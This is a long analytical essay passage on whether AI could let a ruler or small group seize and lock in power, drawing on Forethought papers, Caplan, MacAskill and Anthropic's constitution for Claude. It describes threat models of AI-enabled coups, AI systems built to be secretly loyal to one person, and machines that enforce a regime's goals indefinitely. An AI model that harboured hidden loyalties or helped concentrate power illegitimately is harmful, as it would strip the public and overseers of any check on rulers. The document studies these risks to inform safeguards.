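Suppose every ruler gets a score for how well the public fares, and a score below 20 means disaster. Suppose also that accountable rulers average 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, while unaccountable rulers average 60, with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 1 in 740 accountable rulers will be a disaster, compared with about 1 in 44 unaccountable ones. In this example, unaccountable rulers are about 17 times as likely to be a disaster, even though they do better on average.

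If unaccountable rulers governed all of the world's 200 countries, four or five countries would be disasters at any time. Some of their people could escape abroad, other governments could send food, and the next ruler would probably be better. If one unaccountable ruler governed the whole world, there would be a 1 in 44 chance that everybody lived under a disastrous ruler at once. The expected share of humanity under a terrible ruler is the same in both cases, but people under a world ruler would have nowhere to escape to, and if that ruler's power were also irreversible, they could not hope for a better successor.

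Choosing rulers carefully is unlikely to make up for a lack of accountability. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates how much individual national leaders contributed to their countries' growth, and finds an effect statistically distinguishable from chance for only a few. If economists usually cannot tell who was good for growth even after seeing the results, a public choosing a permanent ruler in advance has little hope of picking well.

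The wider spread of outcomes also includes rulers who would do better than any democracy. Someone who cared mainly about the chance of an extraordinarily good future might accept that risk. For most people, though, a chance of doubling their income would not make up for an equal chance of starving, so a wide spread is worse for them than a narrow one with the same average.

Nobody knows how widely outcomes would vary under rulers who needed no one. Every autocrat in Jones and Olken's data needed a loyal army and human workers to keep the economy running, and the worst of them eventually died.

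## Whether AI will end dependence on the public

The worst rulers of the last century all needed soldiers and workers. Premise 3 assumes that AI could let a future ruler do without them. The premise covers several kinds of dependence, which might end at very different times. For example, a company could replace most of its programmers while every army still relied on human soldiers.

### Why even dictators have needed helpers

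Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case that AI could end this dependence. Like Ball, they start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers from AI that could do these people's work. A leader could have an AI workforce that is openly loyal to him. Someone could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, and officials could use them believing they were neutral. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and gain a huge advantage over anyone who might resist. Once in power, the leader could also replace his own allies with machines, whereas past dictators who purged their generals had to appoint new ones.

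The authors do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default. They think there will be pressure to make military and government systems obey the law, but they worry about leaders who push for personal loyalty instead. In one of their scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but never settle which comes first, an omission that matters only when he gives an illegal order.

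The paper stresses that today's AI cannot do any of this. It assumes systems that surpass the best human experts at the work that matters most for seizing power, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, it reported that many researchers and industry leaders found this plausible within five or ten years. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would need to improve much more to match people at every task.

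### Paid work and taxes

AI would end the leverage that people get from paid work only if it did most jobs, including physical ones, more cheaply than they can. Strikes would then no longer halt production or services.

In late 2026 the economy is far from that point. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers in an August update to their Stanford research, though employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cite Census Bureau surveys in which the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. But such surveys count a firm that drafts emails with AI the same as one that has replaced its accounts department.

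The gap among young workers matters more for the argument. A firm that stops hiring juniors keeps the experienced staff it needs most, so it still depends on its workers for now. That dependence would fade as those people retired and machines took over their jobs, because no younger workers would have learned to do them.

Tax revenue is even further from being independent of human work. If wages collapsed, a government would need to raise enough to fund itself from AI companies or whoever owned the machines. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. The US federal government collects about $5.2 trillion a year, more than four fifths of it from income and payroll taxes. The two companies' combined revenue would cover about 2.6% of that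 total. If half their revenue were profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise about $14 billion, or less than 0.3% of the total.

Chipmakers and cloud companies also pay tax on what they earn from the AI boom, so the whole industry's share of government revenue is larger. Drago and Laine proposed the share of government revenue that comes from AI as a test for the intelligence curse. By that test, the United States still depends on AI far less than Norway depends on oil.

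However, today's level is a poor guide to the future if growth continues. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would exceed present federal revenue in less than four years. Few businesses have grown like that for long, and competition might keep the two companies' profits low even if their sales soared. But a government could go from getting almost no revenue from AI to relying on it within a single presidential term, which is much faster than most countries rewrite their constitutions.

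### Soldiers and officials

Machines could free a ruler from depending on soldiers and officials only if they would fight, make arrests and run ministries on the orders of whoever was in charge. They would not have to replace everyone. Davidson and his co-authors note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. An army could therefore become a much weaker check on its commander well before it was fully automated.

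Armies already use large numbers of drones, but people still build, supply and repair them, and human officers still command the units that use them. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest, but it is about rogue AI systems, which would have to overthrow a government from outside. A head of state already commands the army and can influence what equipment it buys, and so would start with much of what a rogue system would have to seize.

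Officials are a weaker check than soldiers in one respect. An official who objects to an order can delay or resign, but resigning hurts only a ruler who still needs him. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives. Officials resign in protest, which helps him because he already wanted to replace them.

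### Employees of AI companies

An AI company depends on its staff until AI can do their research, engineering and security work. This dependence is probably weakening faster than any other. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The figure warrants some caution because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Help Net Security reported that people at OpenAI still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's AI agents completed successfully.

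Staff at these companies have had great power over their employers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. No other group could have forced the board to give way so quickly, because the company would have been nearly worthless without its employees.

That episode also shows that employees don't necessarily use their leverage to serve the public. OpenAI's board had a formal duty to humanity, and the staff overrode the board to get their CEO back. Many of them owned shares whose value was at risk. Still, in a company with thousands of employees, any of them might notice a plan to abuse its technology and tell a journalist. A company run by twenty people and many AI agents would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

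### Customers and rivals

A company can ignore its customers if they cannot do without its product and nobody else can supply it. AI would end the public's influence as customers if one developer got so far ahead that no rival could catch up, or if developers could earn most of their income from other automated firms.

In November 2026 no developer had such a lead. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundup *AI #195* (2026) described OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and three points behind on another. Google had new models too. Customers who disliked one company's conduct could easily take their business to another.

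The technologist Ramez Naam thinks this will last. He argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that competition between several developers makes monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the risk further. The best open models trail the leaders by a few months, so anyone who lost access to a company's AI could switch to one about as good as what the company was selling a few months earlier. Naam also wants developers to use one another's systems to check for faults. He says he would change his mind about broad access if he came to believe that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

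Others think the AI market is becoming less competitive. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* (2026) recalls that the economist Jason Furman had described the leading edge of AI as fiercely competitive rather than consolidating. By the spring of 2026, according to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to dominate the industry, while Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. The post predicts that computer security will entrench the two leaders. A bank using the second-best AI may lose to a thief using the best, so both have to keep paying for the newest model.

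Google's later releases suggest that the number of close competitors had not fallen as much as he feared. But security also shows that the importance of being a few months behind depends on what the model is used for. Last spring's model is good enough for help with a tax return, but it may be useless to someone trying to stop a company or government that has this autumn's model. The gap would matter even more if the leader's AI were speeding up its own development, because the leader could then use a short lead to gain a longer one.

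An open model needs chips to run on. A small town could download the same model as a government but run only a handful of copies, while the government ran millions. Open models therefore protect customers from high prices better than they protect citizens from a state.

### Elections, courts and regulators

Elections stop mattering if the winner cannot make officials and soldiers obey, or if whoever controls the AI systems that voters consult can decide what those voters believe. Neither had happened in the United States by late 2026. The president's party lost heavily in the November midterm elections, and Jack Blanchard of Politico reported in *What's troubling JD Vance* (2026) that technology shares fell sharply as investors considered what Democratic control of Congress might mean for AI companies. Investors evidently expected the vote to have consequences.

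In the same month Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026) puts the opponents' spending at $378 million. The money may not have decided the vote, since many people may have thought the tax would drive businesses away, but the sum shows how much very rich people can spend against a single ballot measure they dislike.

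In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute that followed tested whether the government and an AI company could penalise each other. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

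Anthropic's refusal hindered the government less than it would have if Claude had been the only capable system. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department almost immediately, which OpenAI said included similar limits. Competition protects customers from AI companies, and it also lets a government turn to another supplier when one company objects on moral grounds.

The table sets this dispute beside other tests from the same year.

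| Event in 2026 | Who could impose a cost | On whom | What cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over military use of Claude | The government | Anthropic | Lost federal and defence business |
| Anthropic's lawsuits | Courts | The government | Suspension or reversal of its measures |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI employees | Employees | AI companies | Embarrassment, and lost work if signatories quit |
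| Voluntary White House accord | The public and the press | Six technology companies | Bad publicity for breaking a promise |
| Illinois law on AI audits | The state | AI developers | Legal penalties |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | The FTC | AI companies | Demands for documents, lawsuits, court orders |
| Midterm elections | Voters | The president's party | Loss of seats and of control of Congress |

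The accord is the weakest of these. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29. As the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed its auditor would face bad press and perhaps the president's anger. Illinois's law is stronger because a company cannot withdraw from a statute.

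The FTC has legal powers over companies, and an official told Reuters it was investigating the whole industry. But the president chooses its members, subject to Senate approval, so it is poor protection against a president working with the companies. Most of the costs in the table fall on companies, and only courts and voters could do much to the president.

Outside scrutiny also depends on what overseers can find out. In December, two committees of the House of Representatives interviewed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, behind closed doors. According to reports relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197* (2026), he mostly said that he did not know or could not recall. IBTimes UK reported in *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) that Huang's prepared statement offered to work with Congress and that members from both parties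 raised concerns afterwards. Huang had resigned in November, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23.

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies could learn more than a committee can in an afternoon. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of this. In her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, which would help them check what companies tell them.

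Courts also need to know whom to punish. When a soldier shoots a protester, a prosecutor can ask who gave the order. If a machine does it, the programmer, the owner and the commander may blame one another. Dean Ball wants rules that make any high-stakes AI action affecting bystanders traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Such rules would help courts continue to hold powerful people accountable, as long as police officers still obey the courts.

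### Reasons to expect dependence to last

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI will soon do most human work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better AI from building useful products and from getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is slower. Their main comparison is with electric motors. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings, rearranged production lines and retrained workers to suit electric power.

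Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill people, because hospitals and regulators demand evidence that it is safe. They also expect people to take on new work as AI does more of their existing work, mainly specifying what AI should do and supervising it. If so, most people would still have labour to withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would concentrate power.

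In a follow-up essay later in 2025, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial, and that AI's effects might resemble those of the Industrial Revolution. They then wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future, so their dispute is largely about timing.

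Events since then fit parts of both views. AI systems have improved very quickly, and the companies that build them took only months to change how they work. The rest of the economy has changed much more slowly, as the survey of US firms suggests.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy is good evidence that workers and taxpayers will keep their leverage for some years, but it is weaker evidence about the few organisations that matter most to someone seeking power. Someone who had automated the army, the security services and the leading AI company could tolerate a country where other workers, such as dentists and plumbers, did their jobs as before. Armies are usually cautious about new equipment, but fear of falling behind an enemy can make them hurry, as happens in Forethought's robot scenario.

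Concentration would also hurt many people who are powerful now. If a group of 25 took control of the world, nearly every general, senator, billionaire and foreign head of government would lose most of their influence. They have money, lawyers and armies they could use to resist, even if they don't care about the public. This protection works only if they notice the danger while they can still act and enough of them refuse when the would-be rulers offer to share power.

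### How likely is extreme concentration?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous author nonplus, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem.

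Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks these routes are less likely mainly because a government can notice when a domestic company is gaining too much power and step in. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is a small example of how much a government can do to a company that displeases it.

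The figures rest almost entirely on judgement. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around the results are wide. Splitting a question into parts can expose a bad assumption, but it can't supply missing evidence. Suppose a route to power requires three events, each with the same chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Few people could tell whether that chance is 50%, 60% or 70%, but the route's overall chance would be 12.5%, 22% or 34% respectively.

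The estimate is also higher than the overall risk because it assumes that both conditions hold. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would put the overall risk at about 11.5%, plus whatever risk remained if either condition failed.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that the head of an AI company uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over. The 8% estimate falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because the range is very broad, the two estimates rest on different conditions, and the people making them have read much of the same work. In one of the group's *AI 2027* scenarios, the government partly nationalises AI and the chief executive ends up as one member of a committee that oversees it. The group considers that outcome less than desirable because the committee holds so much power.

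If these guesses are roughly right, the chance is far too high to ignore. They are also specific enough for critics to dispute. A critic who expects governments to keep watch over AI companies is making a point that nonplus already accepts, and still has to explain what would restrain a government that owned or controlled the best AI.

### AI systems that refuse

One proposal is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers and officials have done.

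Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping with the most extreme and flagrant attempts is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

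These standards are clear enough in ordinary cases, but they are harder to apply after a disputed election, when two candidates both claim to have won and accuse each other of attempting a coup. Human officers face the same problem, but they usually disagree with one another, while copies of a single AI model mostly do not. Suppose each of 100 officers has an independent 5% chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%. If 100 copies of one model all make the same decision, the chance that any of them refuses may be only 5%. Good training could make all 100 copies refuse, which no army could count on from its officers. Buying systems from several developers would reduce the risk that one training mistake affects the whole force.

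Anthropic could override such a refusal by retraining the model. Under the constitution, Claude may object openly but should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction through Anthropic's legitimate processes, because its training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing. That is a good reason for the rule, but the rule makes the check depend on the people who control training. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official processes from training or using Claude harmfully, but outsiders have little way to confirm that these mechanisms would hold against a determined chief executive.

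The constitution also does not fully apply to some models that Anthropic trains for specialised purposes. A government that disliked Claude's refusals could turn to another supplier, as the dispute in early 2026 showed, or build its own system. Anyone who obtained a model's weights could try to train it to stop refusing.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend such rules but do not rely on them alone. They want independent groups to test whether AI systems follow the rules, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop senior executives from using a version without safeguards. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

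The authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while taking power. Some, such as limits that a supplier enforces through its own technology, would be harder to remove because another party would have to consent. The authors also argue that even the most powerful people have a selfish reason to support such rules now, because none of them can be sure who would win without the rules. That reason gets weaker as one of them gains a lead.

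## Whether neglect would become permanent

If a ruler closes the clinics for ten years and then loses power, people will have died, but his successor can reopen them. Neglect counts as a catastrophe in Stead and Hobbs's sense only if the public also cannot correct it for a very long time. Weak incentives do not guarantee this, since many rulers who had little reason to serve their people have lost power, some of them quickly.

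### Neglect and lock-in are separate

Sultan Said kept Oman short of schools for decades, until his son deposed him. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years. This could make a good order permanent as well as a neglectful one. Their examples include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion.

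On one definition, a feature of the future is locked in once the range of likely outcomes has shrunk sharply, even if change is still possible. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people in power might be free to change society and never do it. For example, a ruler might be able to reopen a closed clinic but never do so, which leaves its patients no better off than if reopening it were impossible.

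Lock-in can make any order last. Unaccountable power gives a reason to expect that the lasting order would be a bad one.

### Twenty years or a thousand

A regime with a constant yearly chance p of ending lasts 1/p years on average. If it does harm h each year, the expected total harm is h/p. If the regime governed all eight billion people in the world and its neglect raised the yearly death rate by one per thousand, it would cause eight million extra deaths a year.

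| Yearly chance of ending | Average length | Even chance of having ended by | Chance of lasting a century | Expected extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | Year 14 | 0.6% | 160 million |
| 1% | 100 years | Year 69 | 37% | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | Year 693 | 90% | 8 billion |

If two regimes kill the same number of people each year, the one with a 0.1% annual chance of ending will, on average, kill fifty times as many people in total as the one with a 5% chance, because it will last fifty times as long.

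Under a constant rate, a regime is as likely to fall in its first year as in its five hundredth. Real dictators are in most danger soon after taking power, while they still have many enemies. The danger drops once they have got rid of their rivals and rises gradually as they age. The example also assumes that the yearly harm stays constant and ends with the regime.

That last assumption is often wrong. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. If each autocracy lasts 20 years on average and has an even chance of being followed by another, people will wait an average of 40 years for a democracy.

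### What has ended autocracies, and what AI would change

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession plans have typically brought down totalitarian states. The economist Bryan Caplan puts most weight on succession. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he observes that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then dismantled much of what they had built. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the party had considered only hardliners for the top job in 1985, instead of choosing Gorbachev.

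A ruler who never aged would not need a successor. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that there was an 80% chance an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, disagreed. Finnveden and colleagues cite his analysis, which indicates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. Few dictators lose power to old age, because people in their own circle usually remove them first.

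A regime becomes very durable only when almost every threat to it is gone. Suppose a dictator has a 4% chance each year of losing power to a coup and a 1% chance of dying of old age. He would last about 20 years on average. He would last 25 years without ageing, or 100 without coups. If AI removed both dangers and left only a 0.1% chance each year of some other disaster, he would last 1,000 years. If one more threat of 1% a year remained, the average would be under a century.

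Averages can also hide the rulers who matter most. A commenter on *Against immortality*, an essay about anti-ageing research, worries that perhaps 2% of dictators might work out how to keep control for more than 1,000 years. If 98% of dictators last 20 years and 2% last 1,000, the 2% account for about half of all years spent under dictators. Historical data could hardly rule this out, because 2% of 280 regimes is only five or six, and even a regime with a 5% chance of ending each year has about a 4% chance of surviving 65 years.

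Dictators are already getting older, though not necessarily because they are safer. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes the stable average to democratic institutions, which replace leaders regularly.

AI might do more to prevent coups than to stop rulers from ageing. Finnveden and colleagues divide internal rebellions into those that a regime's essential supporters launch or permit, and those that succeed even though the supporters resist. If loyal AI systems did the supporters' work, nobody could launch or permit a rebellion of the first kind. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human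 mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness, and they expect AI designed for the job to be more dependable.

A popular revolt would then have to defeat the machines. Finnveden and colleagues consider a regime that assigns one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $87,600 a year per person. They report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost per person would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years. They doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone this closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. It might even allow free speech, because people who came to hate the regime could do nothing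 about it.

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after less than thirteen years. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no other serious threat and would have remained dictator for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign army to fear. Several regimes could be almost as safe if technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially between distant star systems.

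Economic failure has threatened regimes less than one might expect. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his account, leaders lost faith because they could see people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea did, but it would then fall behind countries that went on learning from one another. If no freer country existed, the regime could stagnate safely.

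Caplan is writing about totalitarian states, which try to remake how people think and live. He considers ordinary dictatorships much more durable, because many of them provide a tolerable life and can safely let people see the outside world. A ruler who merely neglected the public would not need to change anyone's beliefs, so he could avoid some of the strains that wore down the Soviet Union.

### Machines that keep their instructions

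Even a regime with no enemies can change because the people running it come to want something else. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could prevent this by training an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, putting it in charge of the military and police machines, and storing copies of it in many places. As the working systems learned, the power could reload a stored copy to check that their aims had not changed.

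Finnveden and colleagues explain that data can survive almost indefinitely if computers store several copies and correct any that differs from the rest. The same method works for random errors in judgement. If three copies of an AI system vote, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies.

Voting among copies of an AI system fails if one persuasive argument changes every copy in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restoring fresh copies of the original, giving them the evidence in different orders and seeing whether they agree. If some subject kept causing trouble, the regime could forbid its systems from thinking about it. A very cautious regime could halt philosophy or even technological progress, which would make it more stable at the public's expense.

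Neglect could become permanent even if nobody wanted the public to suffer. The founders might write a constitution that protects the property of whoever owns the machines but forget to include a duty to feed everyone else. Machines that enforced it exactly as written would preserve the omission too.

Finnveden and colleagues assess what is feasible rather than what is likely. They assume that developers learn to align AI of roughly human ability, and that one institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. They think it more likely than not that such an institution could almost eliminate internal changes in its goals, but they admit they cannot identify every way those goals might drift.

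A regime would not need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure themselves for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for example, that a regime has a 5% yearly chance of falling in its first decade, and that this chance halves every decade after that. The regime then has about a 36% chance of never falling. If it does fall, there is a more than 60% chance that it falls in the first ten years, so opponents who wait longer will probably have missed their best chance.

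### Changes of heart

Neglect by an all-powerful ruler need not be permanent, because the ruler can decide to end it. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power later or think hard about what is right. Finnveden and colleagues write that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

But a ruler can keep his options open without giving anyone else a say, by deciding to stay a little longer each time the question of giving up power comes up. MacAskill argues that whatever people value, holding power helps them protect it, and giving it up risks letting someone worse take over. He also thinks a dictator would be less likely than other people to reconsider his morals, because the dictator would never have to defend them in open debate. Some rulers might use technology to make themselves incapable of doubting their religion or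 party.

If a neglectful ruler had a 1% chance each year of a lasting change of heart, the neglect would still continue for a century on average.

A quarrel among twenty rulers could also lead one faction to seek the public's support, or at least break the group's control of the machines. Such a split is probably the public's best hope in the early years, when the rulers still disagree about who gets what. Later, they might settle their differences with the same technology that secures them against everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who distrust one another could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. That would remove a common cause of civil war, and the public would lose one of its chances to end the neglect.

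### Rival countries

The objection with the most historical support is that free countries would survive, since Caplan thinks their existence helped undermine the Soviet Union. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

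In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom suggested that a country or group of countries might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. MacAskill disagrees. He expects AI that improves AI to speed up progress so much that even a small lead could soon become decisive, and he thinks one country or alliance would probably end up far more powerful than all the others.

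Rivals must also be better places to live if their example is to push a regime to reform. Caplan notes that three totalitarian powers, as in George Orwell's *1984*, might be nearly as stable as one, because the elites in each would see only misery abroad. Similarly, if every country automated its economy and then neglected its people, foreign travel would give officials no reason to doubt their own system.

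### Guessing about centuries

All these estimates rest on very little evidence. Caplan says the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so connected that they essentially count as one observation. Nobody has observed a regime run by AGI. People who forecast that a regime would be permanent have generally been wrong, as Hitler was when he promised that his would last a thousand years.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future, because a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles. The comparison shows that settling is possible, but a roulette ball settles because of friction, and it is unclear whether history has anything similar.

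Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of having entered such a state is 63% after 1,000 years. This is a fair reason to expect that something will become permanent, though we can't infer from it whether that will be a tyranny or a democracy.

Caplan defends using rough numbers for such questions by arguing that a risk can be important even if nobody can measure it well. That seems right, and it is a reason to take lock-in seriously, but it doesn't support any particular figure. There is no data to refute someone who thinks Caplan's 5% should be 0.5%.

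### If the regime fell anyway

Even if lock-in is impossible and every regime falls within a few decades, a regime could still kill millions of people before it falls. The worst regimes of the last century also fell or changed, and Caplan estimates that they killed over 100 million civilians. He attributes about 20 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 25 million to Nazi Germany and 65 million to China under Mao, including 30 million who starved during the Great Leap Forward. Historians still dispute the Soviet and Chinese figures, though much lower ones would also be appalling. Those figures come largely from *The Black Book of Communism*, a survey from the 1990s, and two of its contributors objected to its editor's overall total.

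These regimes are evidence that unchecked rulers can do enormous harm, but they are weaker evidence that such rulers would neglect people they did not need. Caplan argues that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary for keeping power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A ruler with machines might have no use for such servants. The Great Leap famine was closer to neglect, but the comparison is discouraging because the famine happened even though Mao's government needed its farmers.

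A world government could do as much harm in less time because it would rule more people. In the earlier example, a neglectful world government that lasted 20 years caused 160 million extra deaths, more than Caplan's total for all three regimes. A world government that killed the same share of its people as the Khmer Rouge did in less than four years would kill two billion.

If the neglect is temporary, the argument still describes a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, though not in the stricter sense that requires permanence. The difference matters most to people who care a great deal about the very distant future. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, removed lock-in from his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He still thought the century would matter a great deal, but billions of years of unpredictable events would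 follow it. For someone living under the regime, even neglect that ended after 20 years could last the rest of their life.

### Binding future governments

People who fear a permanent tyranny may want to rule it out for good. Finnveden and colleagues think that some lasting stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever taking over. For example, a country could train its military AI to uphold certain rights even if later governments ordered otherwise.

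But the people who wrote those rules would then have power over generations who could never vote them out. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Madison worried that a written constitution would be too weak to restrain anyone, but if machines enforced it exactly as its drafters intended, later citizens might be unable to correct the drafters' mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and removing that protection took a civil war and several amendments.

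Caplan sees a similar danger in proposals for countries to unite against threats to humanity. He expects any world government to begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it. He worries that exaggerated fears of doom could persuade people to take that risk. Exaggerated fears of lock-in could do the same. It therefore matters who judges how large these dangers are. *Democratising Risk* calls on scholars of existential risk to be open about their moral and factual assumptions, and to make judgements about such risks more democratic.

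Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which only a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection, could alter an institution. A government might permanently protect elections and let voters decide almost everything else. Someone would still have to settle what counts as a fair election, and whether the public could ever amend that definition. If a large majority could amend it, a popular leader might persuade them to abolish the protection, but if nobody could, any error in it would last as long as the machines that enforced it.
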